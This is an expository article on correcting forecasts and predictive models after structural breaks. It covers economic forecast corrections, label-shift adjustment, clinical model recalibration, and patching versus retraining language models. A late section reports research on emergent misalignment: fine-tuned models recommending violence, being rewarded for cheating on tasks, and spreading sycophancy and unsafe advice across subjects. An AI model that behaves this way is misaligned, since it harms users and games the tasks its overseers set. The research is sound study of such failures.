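The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects forecasts from a panel of economists every quarter in its US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The average forecast tends to respond too slowly to news, so it is often too high or too low for several quarters in a row. Liu and Vasnev corrected this average for four series, using data from 1969 (1981 for consumer prices) to mid-2025 and excluding 2020–22.

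The results below are for forecasts one quarter ahead. Each is the root mean squared error of the corrected forecast divided by that of the uncorrected average, so a number below 1 means the correction helped.

| Series | Whole last error | Half of last error | Half, with last outcome estimated | Half of last published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
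| Industrial production | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

Adding half the error cuts the typical miss by about 15% for three of the series. Adding all of it barely helps those three and makes the consumer price forecasts much worse. One half is close to the best fixed fraction except for consumer prices, where 0.3 is better but cuts the typical miss by only 3%.

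The last two columns matter more to anyone making a forecast, because the 15% gain depends on an error that isn't yet known. When the survey asks in May for a forecast of the third quarter, for example, the latest error would be the one for the second quarter, whose GDP figure comes out in late July. When Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing outcome with the panel's own estimate of the current quarter, only the unemployment forecasts still improved, by 5%. When they instead used the last error that official figures could confirm, adding half of it made the forecasts worse for all four series. Adding smaller fractions did little harm, but the best improved forecasts by about 1% at most.

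Consumer prices after the pandemic are an exception. From 2022 to mid-2025, correcting each forecast by half the last error cut the typical miss by 30%, and using half the older, published error instead still cut it by 11%. These results cover only 14 quarters, but they suggest that an old error can be worth using when forecasters keep missing by a lot in the same direction.

Leaving out 2020–22 also makes the correction look better. With those years included, adding half the last error raises the typical miss for unemployment by 16%, and adding all of it raises the miss by 47%. The pandemic produced enormous errors that did not last, and the correction carried each one into the next forecast. Nobody in mid-2020 could be sure which errors would last. The correction still helped for GDP, but the gain was 10% instead of 15%.

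The gains also shrink when forecasting further ahead, even with the most favorable timing. At four quarters, the best fixed fraction is only 0.1 or 0.2, and it reduces the typical miss by 1 to 3%. More elaborate corrections don't necessarily do better. In a smaller test on six forecasters of unemployment, correcting their average by half its last error roughly halved the mean squared error. Estimating a separate correction for each forecaster and then averaging the results made the mean squared error 21% higher than with no correction.

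A correction can also stop working while its overall record still looks good. In Liu and Vasnev's simulation where errors became much less persistent halfway through, adding half the last error still gave a mean squared error 27% below the uncorrected one over the whole history. A forecaster who judged the correction by its full record would have kept using it, even though it made forecasts worse throughout the second half. When persistence rose instead, the same correction cut mean squared error after the change by 45%.

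### While the shift is still under way

Many shifts are gradual, so a correction based on past errors lags behind them. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) works through an example in which the level closes about 18% of the remaining gap to its new value each period. The noise has a variance of 1, and the full shift is ten times the noise's standard deviation. Adding the first post-break error to the next period's forecast gives a mean squared error of 4.2, compared with 11.8 for no correction.

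One period later, the loss is 20.9 with no correction, 3.5 after adding the latest error to the forecast, and 5.3 after adding the average of the two post-break errors. The average does worse because the older error reflects a level the series has already left. Averaging was the better choice for British earnings in the 1980s, when most forecasts came long after the change.

In 1984 a British law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People moved savings into them, and the money supply measure M1 (cash and current accounts) rose far above the forecasts of existing models. Those models used a market interest rate to measure what people gave up by holding money, and left out the interest that current accounts now paid.

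The repair subtracted the new interest from the market rate, with a weight that rose from 0 towards 1 as people learned about the accounts. Data for the whole period put the weight at about 0.6 after a year and close to 1 after two, but a forecaster at the time could not have known this. The learning curve could first be estimated in the third quarter after the change, but those estimates were too unreliable to use, so the repair began only in the second quarter of 1985. From then on, it cut the typical forecast error over the following eight quarters by 55%.

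An intercept correction did even better at first, using only the recent errors and no theory of why people were holding more money. After three quarters, however, the repaired model was more accurate. Castle and colleagues knew exactly what the law had changed and which interest rate to add. A forecaster without that knowledge would have had to rely on the correction for longer.

Wang and Eck's method, which uses the average effect of similar past shocks, is meant for the first period of a shift, before the shift shows up in the model's errors. In one of their examples, the ordinary forecast of the oil company ConocoPhillips's share price on 9 March 2020 was 10.66 too high. Adding the average effect of five earlier shocks, from 2008 and 2014, reduced the error to 5.68. Giving more weight to the shocks that came in similar market conditions reduced it to 5.04.

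They got much closer by sorting the past shocks into two groups, one for oil supply and one for demand and financial stress, and adding the two effects. The miss was then 0.89, or 0.26 if they first multiplied each effect by 0.9. But they chose the groups and the 0.9 themselves in a retrospective exercise, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would have worked at the time.

Another of Wang and Eck's examples shows how much a corrected forecast's accuracy depends on which past events the analyst considers similar. The example forecasts how volatile a US financial-sector fund would be after the 2016 presidential election. The ordinary forecast missed by 1.68 on their scale. A correction based on the 2012 election and two events around the Brexit referendum reduced the miss to 0.24, while one based on the three previous US presidential elections reduced it only to 1.52.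 Wang and Eck present these cases as illustrations of single dates, and recommend testing the choice of past events on forecasts from many starting dates.

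## Which shifts can be corrected at the output, and when does refitting win?

Correcting a model's output can repair it completely when only the frequency of each outcome has changed, but not when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Refitting can handle both cases, but it needs many recent outcomes because it estimates every coefficient again. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep using the same risk models for years while patients and treatments change.

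### A constant from Bayes' rule

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect a disease at a clinic where 10% of patients have it. Another clinic, where 40% have it, then adopts the model. If the disease produces the same test results in both places, this is label shift, like the shop's bad batch of pumps. Write x for a patient's test results and π for the share of patients with the disease. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, and Bayes' rule gives

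odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The bracket containing x is the same at both clinics. Dividing the new clinic's equation by the old clinic's cancels it:

new odds = old odds × [new π / (1 − new π)] / [old π / (1 − old π)]

The overall odds of disease are 1/9 at the old clinic and 2/3 at the new one, so every patient's odds rise by a factor of 6. A score of 0.30 means odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 6 gives 2.57, which is a probability of 0.72.

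Multiplying every patient's odds by 6 adds log 6, or about 1.79, to their log-odds. This is an intercept correction, but the added number comes from the two disease rates and not from a noisy last error. The correction changes the probabilities by different amounts, raising 0.02 to 0.11, 0.30 to 0.72 and 0.90 to 0.98.

If the old scores were right, a model retrained on unlimited data from the new clinic would give the same probabilities as the corrected scores, so retraining adds nothing. The correction keeps patients in the same order but changes which of them fall above a threshold. A clinic that treats everyone above 0.50 will now treat everyone whom the old model scored above 0.14.

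### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The new clinic may not know what share of its patients have the disease. Two kinds of method estimate that share from the model's outputs, without new labels (the correct answers for the new cases).

One method estimates how common the disease is at the new clinic by counting the model's predictions. Suppose the model flagged 70% of the old clinic's patients who had the disease and 5% of those who did not. If a share π of the new clinic's patients have the disease, the model should flag a share of 0.70π + 0.05(1 − π). If it flags 31%, π must be (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 40%. With more classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues popularised this approach in 2018 under the name black-box shift estimation, since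 it needs only the classifier's predictions.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the probabilities instead. Its procedure, a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts from the old disease share. It corrects every patient's score using the current estimate of the new share, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats. In the example, flagged patients score 0.61 and the others 0.03. The estimated share rises from 10% to 21%, 30% and 35%, and settles at 40%.

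The researchers tested this correction on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of each class, then applied them to patients of whom 20% belonged to the smaller class. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Using the true class shares would have given 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%. But the researchers created the shift by leaving out patients from the smaller class, which kept the appearance of each class the same, and a real change of clinic could alter that too.

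Correcting when nothing has changed can do slight harm, so Saerens and colleagues add a test that compares how probable the new data are under the estimated shares and under the old ones. In ten repetitions on artificial data, the test detected every shift and gave no false alarms.

EM needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.30 should have the disease. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated. In *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) show that this can make EM report a shift when nothing has changed. For example, this happens if 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease and EM starts from that rate, but the model's scores average 14%. They therefore start EM from the model's average score on held-out old data.

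The form of calibration matters too. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, which can leave some classes too probable on average. Alexandari and colleagues add a separate constant for each class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class frequencies. Under the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 images, that error was 0.021 for uncalibrated EM, 0.002 for the better black-box methods, and 0.0005 for EM with the class constants.

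They also tested eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, lowering the healthy share from 73% to 50%. Correcting the outputs added 2.2 percentage points of accuracy without calibration, 2.5 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with the class constants. They did not retrain any models with the new class weights, a step the black-box methods originally required, so the results don't show that output correction beats retraining.

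More recent work improves the estimates but raises doubts about their use. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) first counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, updating the class frequencies after each one. With the class constants and 4,000 labelled images for calibration, its error on CIFAR-10 was 15% lower than EM's under the most extreme shifts and about half of EM's under the mildest.

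But when Zhang and colleagues used such estimates to correct the classifier's outputs, accuracy rose only slightly under extreme shifts and not significantly under milder ones. Alexandari and colleagues had found gains of about 7 points and 1 point respectively on the same photographs, so the benefit depends on the network and the test. Zhang and colleagues also found that, under extreme shifts, the share of each class that the classifier recognised fell markedly on average. The correction lowers the probability of any class that has become rare, so the classifier misses more of that class's few members. This is reasonable if all mistakes are equally serious. A clinic that is especially worried about missing a rare disease can keep the corrected probabilities and act at a lower threshold.

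These methods usually need a batch of new cases. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that they don't address cases that arrive one at a time while the frequencies keep changing.

Moving the correction inside the model does not remove the need for new labels. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) applies such a correction to a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its coefficients. Multiplying that distribution by the class weights has no effect, because the weights don't depend on the coefficients and cancel out. A more careful version changes the coefficients, but only approximates what labelled data from the new setting would give.

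### When a class changes its appearance

All of this assumes that patients with the disease, and patients without it, produce the same test results as before. If they don't, the bracket containing x no longer cancels, and the correct update is

new odds = old odds × (change in overall odds of disease) × (change in P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease))

The last factor generally differs from patient to patient, so no single constant can replace it.

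Suppose the old clinic buys a new scanner. The share of patients with the disease stays at 10%, but the model now flags 20% of healthy patients instead of 5%. It therefore flags 25% of all patients (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90). Both the counting method and EM attribute the increase to more disease. They estimate that 31% of patients have it ((0.25 − 0.05) / 0.65) and multiply every patient's odds by 4. A flagged patient's score rises from 0.61 to 0.86, although the true probability has fallen to 0.28.

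The test for changed frequencies would not catch the mistake, because it relies on the same assumption. With enough patients, it would report a significant shift. A small labelled sample would reveal the mistake, since most flagged patients would be healthy.

Alexandari and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. It does not fit the shop's new return period, which changed the right answer only for customers who write between 14 and 30 days after delivery. Adding a constant to the odds of a refund would also change the answers for everyone else.

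### A new intercept, a new slope or a new model

Once a hospital knows what happened to some recent patients, it can estimate a correction directly. Most of the models in these studies use logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of an outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If L is the old model's log-odds for a patient, the hospital can choose between three updates:

- a new intercept: α + L
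- a new intercept and slope: α + βL
- refitting, which estimates the constant and every weight again

The new intercept has the same effect as the constant from Bayes' rule. A slope β below 1 also pulls the predictions closer together. Models developed on too few patients often need this because they tend to predict risks that are too extreme.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared the three updates on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers fitted the model to US patients from 2007–2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, each time testing it on the next quarter's patients.

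In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017), Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues studied women with a positive pregnancy test whose pregnancy did not show on an ultrasound scan. Their model uses two hormone measurements to predict whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb, or is ectopic (growing outside the womb). They updated it for later patients at the original London hospital and for patients at another London hospital.

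The table gives Brier scores, which are average squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The pregnancy model predicts three outcomes, so its scores can't be compared with those for transplants.

| Update | Transplants, latest quarter's data | Transplants, latest eight quarters | Pregnancy, original hospital | Pregnancy, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
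| None | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.286 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.157 | 0.266 |

For transplants, refitting never beat recalibration and needed far more data to match it. For pregnancies, refitting did only slightly better. At the original hospital, it improved the score by 0.015, compared with 0.014 for recalibration alone.

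Much of the difference comes from the number of outcomes available for each estimate. There were about 60 deaths per quarter, and refitting the transplant model meant estimating 15 numbers, which left about four deaths per number. One of the model's inputs recorded whether a patient had a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient did, so there was no data to estimate that input's weight. The refitted models also ranked patients worse than the old one did.

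The pregnancy data from the original hospital included 128 ectopic pregnancies, the rarest outcome. Refitting had six weights to estimate, so there were about 21 cases per weight. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 10 cases per weight and preferably 20. Refitting also added little complexity, because with three outcomes it estimates eight numbers and recalibration already estimates six.

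The amount of data doesn't explain everything, because refitting the transplant model on eight quarters, with roughly 480 deaths, still gave no advantage. The old model came from 2,853 patients and 508 deaths, so its weights were probably fairly sound. The death rate had clearly changed, falling from 17.8% to 13.2%, and a new intercept can correct for that.

By contrast, the pregnancy model was built on data from only 197 women, 12 of whom had ectopic pregnancies, and its predictions were too extreme at both hospitals. So recalibration and refitting were correcting a flaw in the original model as well as adjusting to new patients. Changing the shape of the curve for the main hormone measurement improved the score at the original hospital further, to 0.153, and adding another hormone improved it to 0.150. Both changes helped more than re-estimating the old weights.

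Neither study establishes how much a hospital would gain in practice. Van Calster and colleagues tested the updates on resamples of the same patients, not on later patients. Schnellinger and colleagues did use later patients, but their quarterly updates relied on one-year survival, which a hospital would not yet know when the next quarter began.

The transplant model was also weak throughout. Giving every patient the average risk for 2010–2015, which was known only afterwards, would have scored about 0.115, better than the model without updates and close to the recalibrated one.

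### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A hospital can let its data decide how much of the model to change. Vergouwe and colleagues devised a closed testing procedure for models with two outcomes, and Van Calster and colleagues extended it to several. It compares the refitted model with simpler alternatives, from the simplest up:

1. Compare the old model with the refitted one. If refitting does not fit the new data significantly better, keep the old model.
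2. Otherwise, compare a new intercept with refitting. If refitting is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare a new intercept and slope with refitting. If refitting is not significantly better, recalibrate both, and if it is, refit.

Each comparison is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the new outcomes are under the refitted model and adjusts for the extra parameters that refitting estimates. The procedure stops at the first test that is not significant, which keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update at the chosen level, such as 5%.

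For the pregnancy model at the original hospital, the three test statistics were 241.6, 169.1 and 20.2, against 5% thresholds of about 15.5, 12.6 and 6.0, so the procedure selected refitting. The last result is clearly significant, but the corresponding improvement in the Brier score was only 0.001. With a large sample, the procedure can detect differences that hardly matter for patients.

It has other weaknesses with small samples. In the transplant study's 24 quarterly updates, it kept the current model 12 times, chose a new intercept three times, a new intercept and slope four times, and refitting five times. Its Brier score was 0.116, slightly worse than the 0.113 from recalibrating every quarter. Schnellinger and colleagues explain that a test on so few patients can miss a real change, and that the new weights may be unstable when it chooses refitting. However, it halved the number of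 updates, which helps where a regulator has to approve each one.

The pattern of errors can also guide the choice. *Learning from drops* (Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a guide to building cancer models, recommends a new intercept when the model still ranks patients well but its average predicted risk is wrong, and a new slope as well if the spread of the predicted risks is also wrong. It recommends re-estimating the weights only when the links between inputs and outcome have changed substantially. The guide generally recommends the simplest update that solves the problem, because estimating each extra number requires more data.

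### When the relationships change

Updating the intercept can't fully correct for a new treatment, because the treatment lowers risk only for the patients who receive it. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, with 3,000 new patients each quarter. They measured the average error on a log scale, where zero means no average error and negative values mean that predicted risks are too high. Once the treatment was spreading, the error was between −0.58 and −1.18 without an update and between −0.25 and −0.33 with a new intercept every quarter. Refitting, which could include the treatment as an input, brought the error within 0.02 of zero.

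Refitting lost this advantage when the model also had to account for a less common illness that affected who received the treatment. In most of the simulated datasets, too few patients had the necessary combination of illness, treatment and death for refitting to work. Tanner and colleagues kept the previous model in those cases, and the average error was then larger than with a new intercept. Bayesian updating did best, with errors of at most 0.04. It starts from the old weights and adjusts them using the new data, so it can add an input without discarding what the old model had learned.

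The same study updated a model of COVID-19 deaths using the records of a million people in the UK, and no method was consistently best. Re-estimating the intercept on data from August to October 2020 made the model severely underestimate deaths from November to January, probably because the new intercept reflected the low death rate of late summer. The error was 3.16 on the log scale, compared with 0.56 for the original model. The refitted model's error was −0.04, but it also used local infection rates, an input that recalibration can't add.

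When the meaning of the inputs changes completely, the old model can do worse than chance. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) describes models that predict whether callers will hang up before anyone answers. After changes in staffing and skills, models trained on the earliest data with a basic set of inputs had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38. AUC is the probability that the model gives a caller who hung up a higher score than one who stayed, so guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on newer data reached 0.72 to 0.77.

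A new intercept can't improve these rankings. Reversing them with a negative slope would give 0.62 to 0.68, still below the newer models. But part of the problem was missing information. With more operational data as inputs, one type of model trained on the earliest period reached 0.715, though another reached only 0.549.

A model can predict average risk correctly and still be inaccurate for individuals. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models that predict outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and updated them when monitoring showed that their calibration had worsened. For deaths and pneumonia, the updates kept calibration stable but did not restore the models' original accuracy. For hospital readmissions, they restored both calibration and accuracy.

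Neither approach was clearly better in other recent results. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) compared recalibration with fitting a new model only to patients from the target setting. The new model's calibration was acceptable in all but one region, but the estimates were about as uncertain as those for recalibration with a slope.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. Without retraining, the calibration intercept drifted from 0.03 to 0.32. Updating the intercept alone could have removed that drift in average risk, so the comparison does not show that the hospital needed to retrain the whole model.

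### How much old data to refit on

Anyone who refits after a break has to decide how much older data to include. As with averaging past errors, older data reduce the noise but add bias. Suppose a forecaster estimates an average from m observations after the break and j from before it. If the break moved the average by d and the noise has variance s², the old observations help when

d² < s²(1/m + 1/j)

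With five new observations, adding one old observation helps if the shift is smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. Adding 20 old ones helps only if the shift is smaller than half a standard deviation.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including data from before the break can also be the best choice for regression models. For models that predict a series from its own past, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the best window depends on the size of the break, which coefficients changed, and whether the series became more or less persistent. Forecasters often don't know the break's date or size.

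The transplant data fit this pattern. When Schnellinger and colleagues refitted the model on only the latest quarter, its Brier score was 0.118. Adding older quarters improved the score to 0.115, then 0.114, then 0.113, when seven eighths of the quarters were old. The data from earlier patients were slightly out of date, but they made the estimates much more stable.

How much a break matters also depends on how a model uses its history. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, generated monthly series of 144 observations and added a single level shift of three standard deviations at different dates. They compared three methods on the last 18 months of each series:

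- Repeating the value from a year earlier suffered only if the shift came within the last season before the forecast.
- Automatic exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy for any shift at least six months old. It coped with a six-month-old shift far better than the other two methods.
- A neural network that read only the latest 18 observations was almost unaffected by older shifts but did badly when the shift fell among those 18.

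The smoothing method did well despite using all the old data because it can give recent observations more weight. The neural network used less history, but after a recent shift that history contained both old and new levels.

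## How do the costs of patching and retraining differ for language models?

Refitting the transplant model meant estimating 15 numbers again. Retraining a language model can alter billions of weights, and because the same weights help produce every kind of reply, fixing one behavior can change others. Patches have side effects too, but they are usually quicker to apply and easier to remove. The forecasters' arithmetic can help compare the two approaches, as long as each of its terms has a counterpart in a chatbot.

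### What corresponds to what

Suppose the coffee-machine shop's staff read 500 conversations and find that in 30 of them, or 6%, the chatbot promised a refund the shop did not owe, up from 1% before the return period changed. The average rate of the unwanted behavior replaces the forecast's level, and the increase of 5 percentage points replaces the forecast error.

Like a forecast error, the excess contains some noise. With 500 conversations, the standard error of a 6% rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or about 1.1 points. With 10,000 it is about 0.24, so this noise soon becomes unimportant for a busy chatbot. Collateral change is the more serious problem, because the patch may also make the chatbot curt or make it refuse refunds that customers are owed. It corresponds to the variance that an intercept correction adds.

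Let d be the excess and K the collateral harm from the patch at full strength, in the same units as d². Suppose that the repair and the side effects both grow in proportion to the patch's strength c, and that harm grows with the square of each. The total harm is then

(1 − c)²d² + c²K

which is smallest at c = d²/(d² + K). The best fraction of a forecast error has the same form, with the noise variance s² in place of K. At full strength, the patch beats doing nothing only if d² is greater than K.

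*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a similar measure as a stand-in for lost performance. If h is the network's activation without steering and x the activation with it, the measure is (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where the matrix Σ sets how much a change in each direction counts. For a steering vector c·v, this equals c²vᵀΣv, so doubling c quadruples it.

The side effects of a patch are systematic, so they do not average out as noise would. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and scored the replies on 67 behaviors. Steering towards each behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. A single trade-off between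 elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation.

K is therefore closer to a bias than to a variance. A forecaster can reduce s² by averaging more errors, but the shop can't reduce K by reading more transcripts. The shop may be able to predict part of K, since Ong and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the main side effects in 68 to 78% of cases before any steering.

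### Where the correspondence breaks

A chatbot's replies have no numerical error, so somebody has to decide which ones count as faults, and no single rate covers every kind of fault. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behavior could have very different mixes of the eight kinds. If the shop tracks only undue refunds, it could bring that rate back to 1% while another fault gets worse.

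The dimensions also interact in ways that are hard to predict. Steering one of Ong and colleagues' models towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other.

The formula for c also assumes a proportional response. Ong and colleagues found this roughly true, but only after they chose, for each behavior, a range of strengths in which the model still wrote normal text. A system-prompt rule has no numerical strength to adjust, and adding "very" to it may do nothing or may change every reply.

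Users also react to the chatbot's replies. Some customers whom the new rule turns away will reword their request until it works, so the excess rate from before the patch may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. The shop manager's forecasts don't have this problem, because customers never see them and correcting one doesn't change how many messages they send. The shop can use the formula to decide what to measure, but not to decide how strong a patch to apply.

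### Delay, testing and lost abilities

While a company retrains a model, the old one stays in use. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated this delay with a simple classifier and a limited number of retrains. On artificial data whose correct labels changed abruptly halfway through, accuracy after the change averaged 49% with no retraining, 62% with retraining whenever errors crossed a threshold, and 70% with retraining on a fixed schedule. Threshold-based retraining did worse than the fixed schedule because random runs of errors triggered it early. Across all the types of change, it used 66 to 77% of its retrains before the change.

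Lengthening the retraining delay from 11 steps to 520 reduced the schedule's performance by less than one percentage point after an abrupt or gradual change, but by 4.9 points when the correct labels switched back and forth every 1,000 steps. A delay therefore does the most harm when the shift is short-lived, which is also when a temporary patch is most attractive. If the delay is longer than the interval between retrains, some retrains are also skipped, because a new one cannot start until the last has finished. With a 520-step delay, a schedule of one retrain every 500 steps loses half of them.

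Dasari's classifier was linear and received the correct answer after every prediction, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. When the classifier also learned a little from each case, the choice of schedule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed between releases, so they are more like the version of the classifier that needed retraining.

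Testing adds to the delay. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark covers eight behaviors and a few checks on general ability. It has 3,202 prompts and requires ten replies to each open-ended one, so a single model may need up to about 32,000 replies, each graded by two other models. Retraining could change any of these results, so a careful developer has to repeat the tests afterward. Patches need tests too. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 replies per model to map the side effects of steering. But staff can withdraw a bad patch at once, so they may reasonably test a minor one less.

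Retraining can also damage a model's existing abilities by overwriting weights they depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ostermann and colleagues list it among the main risks of fine-tuning all of a model's weights.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list later studies that produced it by rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and by training them on wrong advice or even on examples that look harmless individually, such as statements of aesthetic taste.

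Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Some think the training strengthens a badly behaved persona already latent in the model, and others think the model infers an intention from the data. A third group looks for the explanation in the training process itself.

Most of these experiments deliberately trained models on bad examples, whereas a repair would use good ones. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no broad misalignment. This suggests that the danger comes mainly from flawed examples. But flaws are easy to miss, and earlier studies found that even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

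How far does a flaw spread? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then tested them on others. They found a regular relationship between the rate of bad answers on the trained subject, p, and the rate on another subject, q:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

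Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that answered 10% of medical questions badly would answer about 6% of home-repair questions badly. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to 70%.

For all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, one line fitted to the five models under many training settings explained at least 90% of the variation. The lines were less accurate at predicting a model left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice.

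The usual ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope β. In one model, varying the penalty on large weights or using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices to add to the original weights, changed it by at most 0.13. These settings mostly moved a model along its line, so less spread came with less learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise tested different training schedules and found none that clearly kept a model better behaved elsewhere while it learned the narrow task equally well.

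Training only the last three layers did help with unsafe advice, giving a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of subjects. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the models were sycophantic about as often on other subjects as on the trained one. The shop's chatbot gives way to insistent customers. If the shop fine-tuned it on conversations in which tired employees had given way over refunds, the chatbot might do so just as often on questions about electrical safety.

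Mukherjee and colleagues only trained faults into models, so their experiments did not test whether the effects of good examples spread across subjects in the same way. If they do, repairing one subject would help with many others, which would be a strong reason to retrain.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarises the main differences, based largely on Ostermann and colleagues' comparison.

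| Method | What it changes | Main costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rule | The model's input | Takes up space in every conversation; sensitive to wording | Delete the rule |
| Steering vector | Activations | Needs access to the network; can affect other behaviors | Stop adding it |
| LoRA | Adds small trained matrices to the weights | Needs examples and training; hard to combine several cleanly | Remove the matrices |
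| Full fine-tuning | Any or all of the weights | Needs the most data and computing; risks forgetting and unintended changes | Restore a saved copy of the old model |

Restoring a saved copy brings back the old behavior fully but discards every other improvement in the new version. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behavior should be permanent and apply broadly, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. They describe their ratings as indicative because the ratings come from separate studies, few of which compared steering with fine-tuning directly.

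*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 23 methods on two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Each method had to make the model express a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. The next table gives some results for the smaller model, as changes from the unmodified model's scores on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
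|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Strongest steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering by a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Full fine-tuning had a stronger effect than prompting but lost about six times as much relevance. On both models, no steering method beat the prompt without causing more side effects overall. These results cast some doubt on the high rating Ostermann and colleagues give steering for leaving other behavior unchanged.

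Some loss of relevance is inherent in the task, because an answer that includes an unrelated concept tends to stray from the request. The fine-tuning figures also cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. More importantly, adding a concept is different from repairing a fault. The missing experiment is to repair one fault in a large current model separately with a prompt, a steering vector, a filter and fine-tuning, then compare the side effects, cost and time of each repair.

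*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) comes closer to the forecasters' question, though its experiment uses a small text classifier. The classifier sorts requests by what the user wants and passes low-confidence ones to a person. Partway through the experiment, either new topics appeared or some labels swapped meanings. Brom compared several retraining policies with one that only reset the confidence threshold for passing requests on, a kind of output filter. The scoring used a penalty of 10 for a wrong automatic decision and 1 for a human review.

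| Policy | Cost per request, new topics | Cost per request, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| Retraining on a fixed schedule | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| Resetting the threshold only | 0.668 | 0.773 |

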